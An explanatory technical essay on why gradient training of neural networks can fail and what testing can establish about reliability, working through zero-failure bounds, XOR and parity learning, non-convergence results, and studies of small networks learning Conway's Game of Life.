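# Reliability of gradient-based training and the limits of testing learned systems

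## How gradient training works and what a test can establish

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The input, such as an image or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. It repeats this over several layers to produce a final list of numbers. The number of weights ranges from a few dozen in toy networks to hundreds of billions in large language models. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than engineers choosing them one by one. It starts from more or less arbitrary weights and changes them in many small steps until the outputs agree reasonably well with a collection of examples.

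Gradient training can fail in two ways. It may never produce a usable network, in which case the developer usually discards the result and tries again. Or it may produce a network that looks usable but gives wrong answers on inputs that nobody has tried. How often each failure happens and how anyone could find out are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

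The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The whole aim of training is to reduce it.

The simplest possible network has one weight, w, and returns w times its input. Suppose the training data hold a single example: for the input 2, the right output is 6. A common choice of loss is the squared error, here (2w − 6)². With a starting weight of 1 the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at any weight is its derivative, 8w − 24, which at w = 1 comes to −16. A negative slope means that a small increase in w will lower the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the weight a little way against the slope:

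new w = old w − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small constant that the developer picks. At 0.05, the first step moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. The next step moves the weight to 2.28, and the loss falls to about 2.07. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to w = 3, where the loss is zero, so the procedure approaches the right weight without being given it. With a learning rate of 0.3, however, the first step moves the weight from 1 to 5.8, the loss rises to 31.36, and every later step overshoots by more. Training can therefore fail even in this simple case, where the network is able to represent the solution.

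In a real network the slope becomes the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass through the layers. The loss in the example forms a single bowl, but with more weights, gradient descent can get stuck. If a network has two weights and returns v × w × input, any pair with vw = 3 is a perfect solution. At v = w = 0, though, both slopes are exactly zero, so gradient descent starting there never moves and the loss stays at 36. Larger networks also have flat regions, and hollows where the loss is still high. The usual explanation for why these seldom trap a very large network is that a true dead end needs the loss to rise in every one of billions of directions at once, which is a plausible heuristic but not a proof.

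A bad starting point can ruin training, so developers draw the starting weights at random, which makes special points like v = w = 0 very unlikely. The order of the training examples is also random, and some designs randomly change the network during training. A single number, the random seed, determines all these choices. A training run is one execution of the procedure, from starting weights to final network. Two runs that differ only in their seeds generally produce different networks.

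Most training also approximates the slope. Computing it exactly over millions of examples before every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch. The steps are then quick to compute but noisy, and some of them raise the loss. Adam, a widely used variant, keeps a running average of each weight's recent slopes and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This gives each weight its own step size. In the one-weight example, Adam's first step moves w by about the learning rate, whether the slope is −16 or −0.016. This helps when slopes differ greatly in scale across a network, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach a good solution.

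### What it means for training to have worked

People say that training "worked" in at least three senses. The weakest is that the loss became low. A network with enough weights can reproduce its training examples, including any wrong labels, and still be useless on anything else. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and score the finished network on them. A good result on this held-out test is a stronger sense of success, because the network cannot have memorised the answers. The third sense, which is the one users care about, is that the network behaves as wanted in use.

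Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so they share its gaps. If every photograph in a collection shows a road by day, a network that fails at night can still get an excellent held-out score. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, trace some of the confusion about testing to different uses of the word. Machine-learning researchers use "testing" to mean estimating prediction accuracy on held-out data, while software engineers use it to mean examining a system's behaviour more widely, including its robustness and its interaction with other components.

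Distinguishing the senses of success also means distinguishing two rates. The training success rate is the share of a procedure's runs that meet a stated criterion, such as 90% accuracy on a held-out test. A run that misses the criterion is a failed run. The failure probability is a property of one finished network rather than of the procedure, and is the chance that the network errs on an input from its conditions of use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a quantity of this second kind for classification networks, the probability of misclassification per random input.

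Suppose that 99 of 100 training runs produce a network that passes the 90% accuracy criterion. Each of those 99 networks may still err on nearly one input in ten, and they may all err on the same inputs. Another procedure might succeed in only one run of 100 but in that run produce a network that computes exactly the right function. A high training success rate is therefore evidence about a network's failure probability only through the criterion for success, and a criterion of 90% accuracy cannot support a claim of 99.99%.

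The failure probability also needs a stated set of conditions. Reliability engineers describe these with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. If P(x) is the probability of input x, and F(x) is 1 when the network fails on x and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all inputs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes that two people using the same program can face different failure probabilities. For example, if a network misreads every handwritten date and nothing else, its failure probability is 0.01% for someone with one such date in every 10,000 inputs, but may be 50% for someone who digitises old parish registers.

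For the same reason, the number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. In his illustration, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

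### Exhaustive testing and its alternative

The most direct way to learn F(x) is exhaustive testing, which means trying every x. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the standard argument against relying on it in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them over its working life, but its users still wanted every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would need. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal errors but can never show that there are none.

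The "never" has an exception when a system has no memory and its set of inputs is finite. Sifakis (2023) notes in *Testing System Intelligence* that a tester with access only to inputs and outputs can test such a system exhaustively. In practice the set must also be small, as it is for a network that reads a tiny grid of on-off cells.

Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the mechanism rather than treat it as a black box. In a companion essay, *On the reliability of programs*, he described how someone who studies the internal structure can see that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. For instance, an adder for 27-bit numbers chains together identical one-bit stages. An engineer can check one stage on its eight possible inputs and then reason along the chain, instead of testing quadrillions of input pairs. Ordinary software allows a good deal of this reasoning, because a programmer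 wrote each line for a purpose, and another programmer can compare that purpose with what the line does.

Reading a trained network's code reveals little about whether the network is good. The same short program can run a good network or a bad one. The two differ in their weights, and there is no specification of what any particular weight should be. Marijan and Gotlieb write that people build conventional code deductively, whereas training produces the system's logic inductively from data, so a fault may lie in the data even when the code is flawless. Often there is no full specification of the outputs either. Nobody can define "cat" in terms of pixels, which is why one would train a network to recognise cats.

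Researchers have tried to adapt structural checks from software testing to neural networks. Software testers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and the equivalent for networks is the share of units that the tests activate. Marijan and Gotlieb report that a tester can easily find a set of inputs that activates every unit while the network remains vulnerable to trivial manipulations of its input. Researchers have proved stated properties of some small networks, including networks for aircraft collision avoidance, so Sifakis's claim that neural networks can only be validated empirically is too strong as a general claim. Most networks in use, however, can only be tested on samples of possible inputs.

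### The zero-failure bound

Sampling can still support a definite claim. Let p be the unknown failure probability of a network, and suppose that a tester runs n independent tests and all of them pass. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The conventional limit for luck is 5%, which gives the equation

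(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Any larger failure probability would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, and in this sense 3/n is a 95% upper limit on p. The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

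For n = 1,000 the limit is 0.3%, or one failure in about 330 uses (the exact solution is 0.299%). At p = 0.3%, a user should expect three failures in the next 1,000 inputs, and the chance of another 1,000 passes in a row would be only 5%. A network that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass the test 37% of the time. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a claim of one failure in a million needs about three million passes without a failure. The targets for aircraft software and self-driving cars are far too strict for a test programme to verify this way.

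All of this assumes that the tests are independent, their inputs come from the operational profile, the system stays unchanged, and the judge of each answer is reliable. Any of these assumptions can fail in ordinary practice.

Test results are not independent when test writers produce many variants of a few questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of tests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of related tests in a group and ρ is the correlation of results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand tests then carry roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats the adjusted count as a first approximation, but the correction certainly lowers the count.

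A mismatch between the tests and the operational profile is a more serious problem, because dividing by a simple factor does not correct it. If failures occur on inputs that testers almost never try but users almost always supply, then, as Kaur points out, a clean test record puts no upper limit on the failure probability in use. This matters in practice because many tests are deliberately unrepresentative. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults, and so favours hard or suspicious cases, from testing that estimates how a system will perform in service. If testers know how often each class of input occurs in use, they can re-weight the results to match, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes for AI systems, but this cannot help with a class that has no tests.

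Retraining a network during testing breaks the requirement that the system stay unchanged. If a developer finds a failure at test 400 and retrains the network, the first 400 results belong to a different network, and the count has to begin again on fresh tests. Repeated restarts also make it more likely that some version will pass by chance. If each retrained version still has a failure probability of 0.3%, any one of them has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tests without a failure, but the chance that at least one of ten versions does so is 40%. Even with a fixed system, a bound computed for a fixed number of tests loses its guarantee if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good enough. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct a bound that remains valid under continual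 checking. It limits the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, so a developer must account separately for the kinds already known.

Lastly, a person or program has to judge whether each answer was right. If the judge notices only half of all failures, the true limit on the failure rate after 1,000 apparent passes is 0.6%. Li and colleagues allow for a cheap automatic judge, such as another language model, provided that the tester also collects some correct labels. The test supports claims only about what the judge checks. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that turns plain English into a formal modelling language, correcting its drafts until a checker finds no errors. All 604 trial cases eventually passed the checker, which gives a 95% limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate for cases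 from the same mixture. But this is only the rate of failing to satisfy the checker, and a translation could satisfy it and still not mean what the writer intended.

The same bound applies when the trials are training runs instead of inputs to a network. In that case, n is the number of seeds, which is usually small, and the bound is on the share of runs that fail. If five out of five runs succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 45%, and with twenty out of twenty it is still 14%. Testing a trained network on more inputs does not lower these limits, because the network comes from a single training run.

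## Gradient descent on XOR and parity

For a very small task such as XOR, the starting weights determine which training runs will fail. One can therefore calculate the success rate from how often weights that lead to failure occur, instead of estimating it by counting runs. A wide enough network almost always learns XOR. Gradient descent fails on parity, which extends XOR to many inputs, for a different reason, and making the network wider does not help.

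### XOR with four hidden units

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the task of deciding whether exactly one of two on-off inputs is on. If 1 stands for on and −1 for off, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label +1, while (−1, 1) and (1, −1) have the label −1. Each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the classes, and a network needs a hidden layer between input and output.

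Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, analysed a network whose hidden layer has k positive units and k negative units. Each unit applies ReLU, which returns the weighted sum of the inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the results of the positive units and subtracts those of the negative units. Training changes the weights inside the units but not these signs. The loss on each example is 1 − label × output, or zero if that is negative, so an example stops affecting the weights once the output has the same sign as the label and a magnitude of at least 1.

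The smallest network that can represent XOR has k = 2, or four hidden units. In one solution, the positive units have weights (½, ½) and (−½, −½), the negative units have weights (−½, ½) and (½, −½), and each unit is nonzero on a different input. On the input (1, 1), for example, the unit with weights (½, ½) returns 1 and the other three return 0, so the network correctly outputs 1.

Gradient descent starts from tiny random weights. Suppose a positive unit starts at (0.01, 0.02). Its weighted sum is 0.03 on (1, 1) and −0.03 on (−1, −1). ReLU has a slope of zero wherever the sum is negative, so the example (−1, −1) has no effect on this unit, while (1, 1) pulls its weights towards (1, 1). The other two examples can move the weights only along the line through (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), so they leave the unit's sum on (1, 1) unchanged. A positive unit that starts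 on the side of (1, 1) therefore stays there throughout training.

Each of the two positive units is equally likely to start on the side of (1, 1) or the side of (−1, −1), so they start on the same side half the time. If both start on the side of (1, 1), both return zero on (−1, −1). The negative units can only subtract, so the output on (−1, −1) never rises above zero, although the label is +1. The same reasoning applies to the negative units and their two inputs. The units cover all four inputs only if each pair starts on opposite sides, which has probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Gradient descent therefore ends with an error on some input with probability at least 0.75.

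In a failed run, all the units eventually return zero on the missed input. The slope is then zero, so the loss on that input stays at 1. The network has reached a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, even though much better weights exist.

### Why extra width helps

A wider network makes more draws, so it is more likely to cover every input. The chance that all k positive units start on the same side is 2^(1−k), so the chance that both kinds of unit cover both of their inputs is (1 − 2^(1−k))². This is 25% for k = 2, 56% for k = 3, 88% for k = 5 and 99.6% for k = 10. For k = 50, the chance of missing an input is about one in 280 trillion. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent reaches zero loss with probability at least about 99.7% when k is above 16. Their guarantee is weaker than the coverage calculation suggests because their proof requires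 a fairly even split between the sides, not just one unit on each.

They also trained networks with k = 2 and k = 50 and plotted the weights of every unit. With k = 50, the units pointed in all directions at the start, then gathered into clusters around the four inputs, and training reached zero loss. With k = 2, no unit pointed in one of the needed directions at the start, and training stopped at a local minimum. The plots illustrate the mechanism, but they do not show how often training succeeds because no counts of repeated runs are given.

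The 75% figure is specific to this set-up, which has fixed output signs, no constant terms in the sums and small starting weights, and uses all four examples in every step. For example, if training could also change the output signs, a surplus positive unit might become a useful negative one. The theorem still establishes that a network's ability to represent a solution is weak evidence that training will find it.

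In a larger version of the task, the input is a list of pairs and the network must decide whether any pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Brutzkus and Globerson trained networks of each width 100 times, using a new set of 12 examples each time. The number of runs with no training errors rose from 62 with four hidden units to 100 in the widest networks. Width also affected whether a network that fit the training data had learned the correct rule. If every positive example contains both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a network can fit the data perfectly by detecting only one of them. For training sets of this kind, they proved that the network with k = 2 reaches zero training loss but misclassifies certain inputs with probability at least about 69%. With k of at least 120, training finds the correct rule with probability at least about 99.5%.

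Some evidence suggests that the same mechanism operates on real data. Brutzkus and Globerson trained a network with 120 filters (small pattern detectors) on images of handwritten digits, grouped the filters into four clusters, and used the cluster centres as the starting filters of a four-filter network. This small network performed nearly as well as the large one, and better than a four-filter network with random starting weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which comes up again with the Game of Life, extends this idea to whole subnetworks with lucky starting weights.

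Extra width can also help training escape a local minimum. Suppose a network is at a local minimum, and replace one hidden unit, whose output weight is a, with two copies whose output weights are γa and (1 − γ)a. The new network computes the same function for every γ, so its loss is the same and its slope is still zero. But the two copies can now change independently, which typically turns the minimum into a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, tested how often training stops at these duplicated solutions. In small networks without constant terms, 10% to 30% of runs did. Adding constant terms removed nearly all of the stable points, which suggests that they matter little in ordinary networks.

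### Parity and uninformative gradients

The parity of a list of bits is odd if the list contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. XOR is the parity of two bits. In the learning problem discussed here, only a hidden subset of the d input bits counts, and the learner has to find the rule from labelled examples. Each bit is either in the subset or not, so there are 2^d possible rules.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on randomly chosen parities of d-bit inputs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. A shortage of units cannot explain the failure, because the hidden layer had 10d units and 3d/2 are enough to represent any of these parities.

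The explanation is that the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is correct. Write p(x) for the network's output on input x, h(x) for the correct label (+1 or −1), and g(x) for the slope of the output with respect to one weight. With the squared error, halved for convenience, the slope of the loss is the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x)) × g(x)

The correct rule enters only through the average of h(x)g(x), which measures how strongly g is correlated with h. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. In geometrical terms, the 2^d parities are 2^d directions at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of g along all these directions add up to its squared length. The average squared component is therefore only 1/2^d of that squared length. Summing over all the weights gives the bound

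variance of the gradient across rules ≤ G² / 2^d

where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the same bound for a range of classification losses. It applies to any network whose output has a well-defined gradient, however wide or deep.

For d = 30, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible rules. The typical difference between the gradient for one rule and the average gradient is at most G/2^15, or G/32,768. By Chebyshev's inequality, at any given set of weights, the gradient is within ten times that distance of the average for at least 99% of the rules. The gradient may be large and still point in nearly the same direction for almost all rules. This differs from the vanishing-gradient problem that affects some deep networks, where the gradient itself is small.

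Estimating the gradient from B random examples also adds noise, which can be around G/√B. Reducing the noise to G/32,768 would require about a billion examples in a single training step, roughly as many as there are different inputs.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the rule easily if all the labels are correct. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be 1 for bits in the hidden subset and 0 for the rest. Each example then gives one equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose the input 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even. The equations are v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the last gives v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the rule with probability above 99.9%, and the calculation takes tens of thousands of elementary operations. Elimination combines individual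 examples exactly, whereas gradient descent averages over them, which removes almost all trace of the rule. However, a few wrong labels can spoil the whole elimination.

The gradient bound does not prove that stochastic gradient descent can never learn parity. The formal impossibility result assumes that the learner receives each gradient with a tiny arbitrary error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the rule from the exact gradients on a list of random inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that gradient descent could learn random parities in a practical number of steps if the starting weights were carefully designed. But such a design would amount to building a special-purpose algorithm into the network, which is different from ordinary training.

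The bound also doesn't cover a rule that is known in advance, because it averages over possible rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a network which reads bits one at a time and carries a memory can learn the parity of all the bits, since it only has to flip a stored value at each 1. But for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with small random perturbations fails on every fixed parity above a certain size. The older theory implied only that, for any given algorithm, some parity must be hard.

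The obstacle is weaker when the hidden subset is small. If the subset is known to contain exactly three of the 30 bits, there are only 4,060 possible rules. The same bound then permits typical differences of up to G/64 between gradients, about 500 times as large as before, and a batch of a few thousand examples could reveal them. This does not guarantee success, but it explains why sparse parities, whose hidden subsets are small, are much more promising targets for gradient descent. The number of rules still grows roughly as d³ for subsets of three, and faster for larger subsets.

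### Supervising the intermediate steps

Another way to strengthen the gradient is to provide labels for parts of the task. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a sloping line, and trained it to output the parity of the number of lines that sloped downwards. One part of the network scored each image, and another part combined the scores. End-to-end training used labels only for the final answer, while the alternative also used a label for the slope of each line.

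With the extra labels, training reached a good solution in 2,500 steps. End-to-end training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. Both parts of the task were easy on their own, and the end-to-end loss measured exactly what the researchers wanted.

Researchers who had previously run a similar experiment blamed local minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the ratio of useful signal to random noise in the gradient at the start of training, and found it extremely small for end-to-end training with three or more images. They also proved, for a simplified version of the task, that the information in the gradient decreases exponentially with the number of images. Their explanation is more convincing for this case, because a local minimum would not explain why the gradient is uninformative at the starting point. Extra width may help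 a run avoid a local minimum, but a lack of signal requires different labels or a different algorithm. Intermediate labels require someone who knows the steps and can label them.

### The best weights and good enough weights

In the XOR task, the best possible weights give zero loss, and a network stuck in a local minimum gives a wrong answer. Most real tasks have a wide range of outcomes between these two. The global minimum is the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can achieve, but a network with a slightly higher loss can still be useful.

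Arnulf Jentzen and his co-authors have proved that common training methods usually miss the global minimum, the lowest possible training loss. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) showed this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or similar units and squared error. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Hannibal, Jentzen and Do, 2024) extended the result to deep ReLU networks. The probability of missing it approaches 1 as the networks grow wider or deeper, for both Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent and at any learning rates.

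The proof relies on inactive units, whose weighted sums are negative on every permitted input. Their slopes are always zero, so training never changes them. In a network with one input between −1 and 1, a unit is inactive if its constant term is negative and larger in size than its weight. This happens a quarter of the time when both are drawn from the same normal distribution. Among 100 units, about 25 will be inactive, and the chance of having fewer than three is about one in five billion. Hannibal and colleagues proved that a network with at least three inactive units in its first hidden layer cannot match the best loss of a fully active network, so the loss stays above the minimum however long training continues.

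The same mechanism ruins the small XOR network, which gives the wrong output for an input if it loses one of its four units. In a network of 100 units, losing 25 may hardly affect the loss. The theorem does not quantify the shortfall, and Hannibal and colleagues stress that their result does not mean that training fails.

The assumptions also limit where the result applies. The training inputs must all be different, and the lowest possible training loss must be above zero. A wide enough network can fit any finite set of distinct examples exactly, so the second condition requires the training set to grow with the network. The input dimension also matters. For an image of 784 pixels, with values between −1 and 1 and the same normal distribution as before, the chance that a given unit is inactive on the whole range of inputs is below one in 10^100. The argument from width therefore does not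 apply in practice to image networks of any realistic size with such starting weights.

*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) drops the requirement that the network grow. Its theorem concerns the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs and covers every fully connected network with at least one hidden layer, provided that the activation function has a flat stretch and the right output is not constant. The theorem guarantees only that the probability of missing the optimum is above zero. If a whole layer is inactive at the start, the network gives the same output for every input, however long it is trained. In the one-input example, a layer of ten units is entirely inactive about once in a million runs. Under further conditions, the probability of missing the optimum approaches 1 for very deep networks.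 Many language models use smooth activation functions without a flat stretch, and connections that bypass layers, so these theorems do not apply to them directly.

In *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) proved a positive result for the much narrower case of networks with one input, one hidden layer and one output. With high probability, training from a single random start avoids all the bad local minima and ends at a point where the slope is zero and the loss is close to the best possible. Both the remaining loss and the chance of failure shrink as the hidden layer gets wider.

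In the proof, training changes only the constant terms, not the weights that multiply inputs. The proof also assumes an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a target function that always increases. The version for units whose outputs stay between 0 and 1 also needs starting weights inside the units on the order of 300,000 or more for a hidden layer of 100, which no practical network uses. The evidence for ordinary training comes from simulations in which Ibragimov and colleagues trained all the weights of shallow and deep networks with stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The runs typically missed the global minimum but reached a loss very close to it.

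Some training runs that appear to have settled have not reached a minimum. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in which the loss falls very slowly while the output weights of two units grow without limit in opposite directions. Training entered these channels with substantial probability on every dataset they tried, and the result looked like an ordinary flat minimum unless someone inspected the weights. Losses in the channels were similar to those at true minima, so stopping there seems to make little difference to training loss.

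## Small networks learning the Game of Life

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under a fixed rule. It suits the study of training failures because a person can write down weights for a very small network that follows the rule perfectly. If training fails in a network of the same shape, the cause cannot be a lack of capacity. For one step of the game, researchers can also test a trained network on every relevant case.

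### A correct network with 25 weights

A cell's next state depends only on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. The cell will be alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, keep its present state if exactly two are, and be dead otherwise.

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position on the grid. Their smallest network has 25 weights, counting constant terms. Two ReLU units each take a 3 × 3 patch as input and have nine weights and a constant. A third unit combines their outputs using two weights and a constant, and a final unit with one weight and a constant converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

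They also worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the problem. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the centre cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. The first three units compute

a = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3)

b = ReLU(N + c − 2)

result = ReLU(b − 10a)

For a dead cell with three live neighbours, a is 0 and b is 1, so the result is 1 and the cell comes alive. A fourth neighbour raises a to 1 and b to 2, and 2 − 10 is negative, so the result is 0. A live cell gets a result of 1 with two neighbours (a = 0, b = 1) or three (a = 0.1, b = 2). The final unit only pushes these results to within a few billionths of 0 or 1. The output depends only on N and c, so checking all nine values of N for each value of c, 18 cases in all, proves the network correct.

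### How often training found a solution

Springer and Kenyon drew the starting weights from a normal distribution and trained each network with Adam on one million random boards of 32 × 32 cells. For each board they picked a density uniformly between 0 and 1, then made each cell alive with that probability. Cells beyond the edge always counted as dead. They trained 64 networks for each setting and counted a network as a success only if it predicted every cell correctly.

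Of the 64 networks with 25 weights, 3 (4.7%) succeeded. So few successes give only a rough estimate of the training success rate. The exact binomial method, described in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. At a true rate of about 1%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at about 13%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Anyone planning to train until a run works would need about 63 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success at the observed rate, but about 300 at the bottom of the interval and 22 at the top.

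Some of the failed networks ended up predicting that every cell would be dead. When densities are drawn uniformly, only 14% of cells are alive after one step, so this prediction is right for 86% of cells. Springer and Kenyon left these networks' loss curves out of their graphs for clarity, but the networks still count as failures in the success rates.

The density of the training boards also mattered. When every board had a density of 0.35, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about twice the rate at 0.40 and three times the rate at 0.30. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the best density is the one that leaves the most cells alive after one step, about 0.38. But the share of cells left alive is 37% at a density of 0.35, 36% at 0.40 and 34% at 0.30, and these differences seem too small to explain such a sharp peak in the success rate. With so few successes at each density, chance may account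 for part of the peak.

Wider networks did much better. More than half the runs succeeded at three times the minimal width, where the network has 85 weights. Springer and Kenyon also trained networks to predict the board several steps ahead, repeating the first two layers once for each step. Two-step networks needed four times the minimal width to pass 50% success, while networks for three, four and five steps stayed below 50% even at 24 times. The four-step networks did better than the three-step ones at large widths, so the results don't show a simple rule for how the necessary width grows with the number of steps.

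None of the minimal networks for two or more steps succeeded. By the zero-failure bound, applied here to successes, 0 successes out of 64 still allows a true success rate of up to 4.6%, so this result does not show that training can never work.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Springer and Kenyon interpret these results using an idea from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). That paper proposes that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone from the same starting weights to match the whole network's accuracy in no more steps.

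To find winning tickets, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values, and repeated the cycle several times. In networks that classified small images, they found winning tickets with at most 10% to 20% of the original weights. As a control, they kept the same connections but drew new starting weights. A digit recogniser cut to 21% of its size learned 2.5 times as fast with its original starting weights as with new ones, and its accuracy was half a percentage point higher. The connections alone therefore could not explain the ticket's success, although the network still learned from an unlucky start and was only slightly less accurate.

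Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets, though they described this as untested. The Game of Life allows a rough check. A network of three times the minimal width has six units in its first layer and three in its second. Choosing two of the six and one of the three gives 45 copies of the minimal network. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of a lucky start, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. But the copies overlap. At most three can be separate, and three copies alone would give a success rate of only 13%. The observed rate of over 50% lies between these figures. This is compatible with the conjecture, but a wide network could also succeed by combining units in ways that no minimal network can.

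Springer and Kenyon tested the role of luck more directly. They took the starting weights of one successful minimal network, reversed the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, and trained again, with 128 runs for each number of reversals. Reversing one sign made training fail about 20% of the time, and reversing four to six made it fail more than half the time. Adding a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 to every weight made about 36% of runs fail.

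There are only 25 ways to reverse one sign, so the 128 runs must include many repeats, and all of them started near one lucky set of starting weights. The 20% failure rate might mean only that about five of the 25 signs were essential. The altered starts succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 4.7% for fresh random weights, so the lucky weights seem to occupy a region rather than an isolated point.

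Signs matter in much larger networks too. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) studied a standard image classifier with 90% of its weights removed. One method, which alternates between training the full network and a reduced one, reached 74.7% accuracy. The same reduced network did equally well when trained from the learned signs with random sizes, but reached only about 71% when trained from the learned sizes with random signs. But about half of the signs had changed since the start of the original training, so in this case the large network found the right signs during training rather than simply starting with them by luck.

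### Changing the activation function

Springer and Kenyon used ReLU throughout. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (June 2026), Ahmed and Davis reported training the same minimal layout with other activation functions. They used Adam with the same learning rate, but fixed the density at 0.5 and joined opposite edges of the board, so no cell was at an edge. They studied only one-step prediction.

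PReLU, one alternative to ReLU, also leaves positive sums unchanged but multiplies negative sums by a learned slope instead of returning zero. With PReLU, 124 of 128 runs succeeded. Another network, PolyKAN, uses a quadratic function with three learned coefficients for each unit, and all 128 of its runs succeeded. These networks have 28 and 34 trainable numbers, respectively, but the extra numbers do not explain the improvement. With the PReLU slope fixed at 0.25, which leaves 25 trainable weights, 59% of runs still succeeded. SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU with no extra trainable numbers, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

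*Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (Bibin and Dereventsov, 2024) had already shown that the minimal network was easier to train than it seemed. Bibin and Dereventsov left out the final unit, which reduces the number of weights to 23, and trained on random boards with a density of 0.38. Using Adam, 24 of 100 runs succeeded with ReLU, and 89 of 100 succeeded when they replaced ReLU in the first layer with tanh, an S-shaped function. They chose the learning rate that gave the most successes on the same training data, so these success rates may be slightly inflated.

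The table compares one-step results for minimal networks from the three studies, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Year of study | Activation function | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ReLU | 3 of 64 | 1% to 13% |
| 2024 | ReLU | 24 of 100 | 16% to 34% |
| 2024 | tanh, then ReLU | 89 of 100 | 81% to 94% |
| 2026 | ReLU | 0 of 16 | 0% to 21% |
| 2026 | tanh | 0 of 16 | 0% to 21% |
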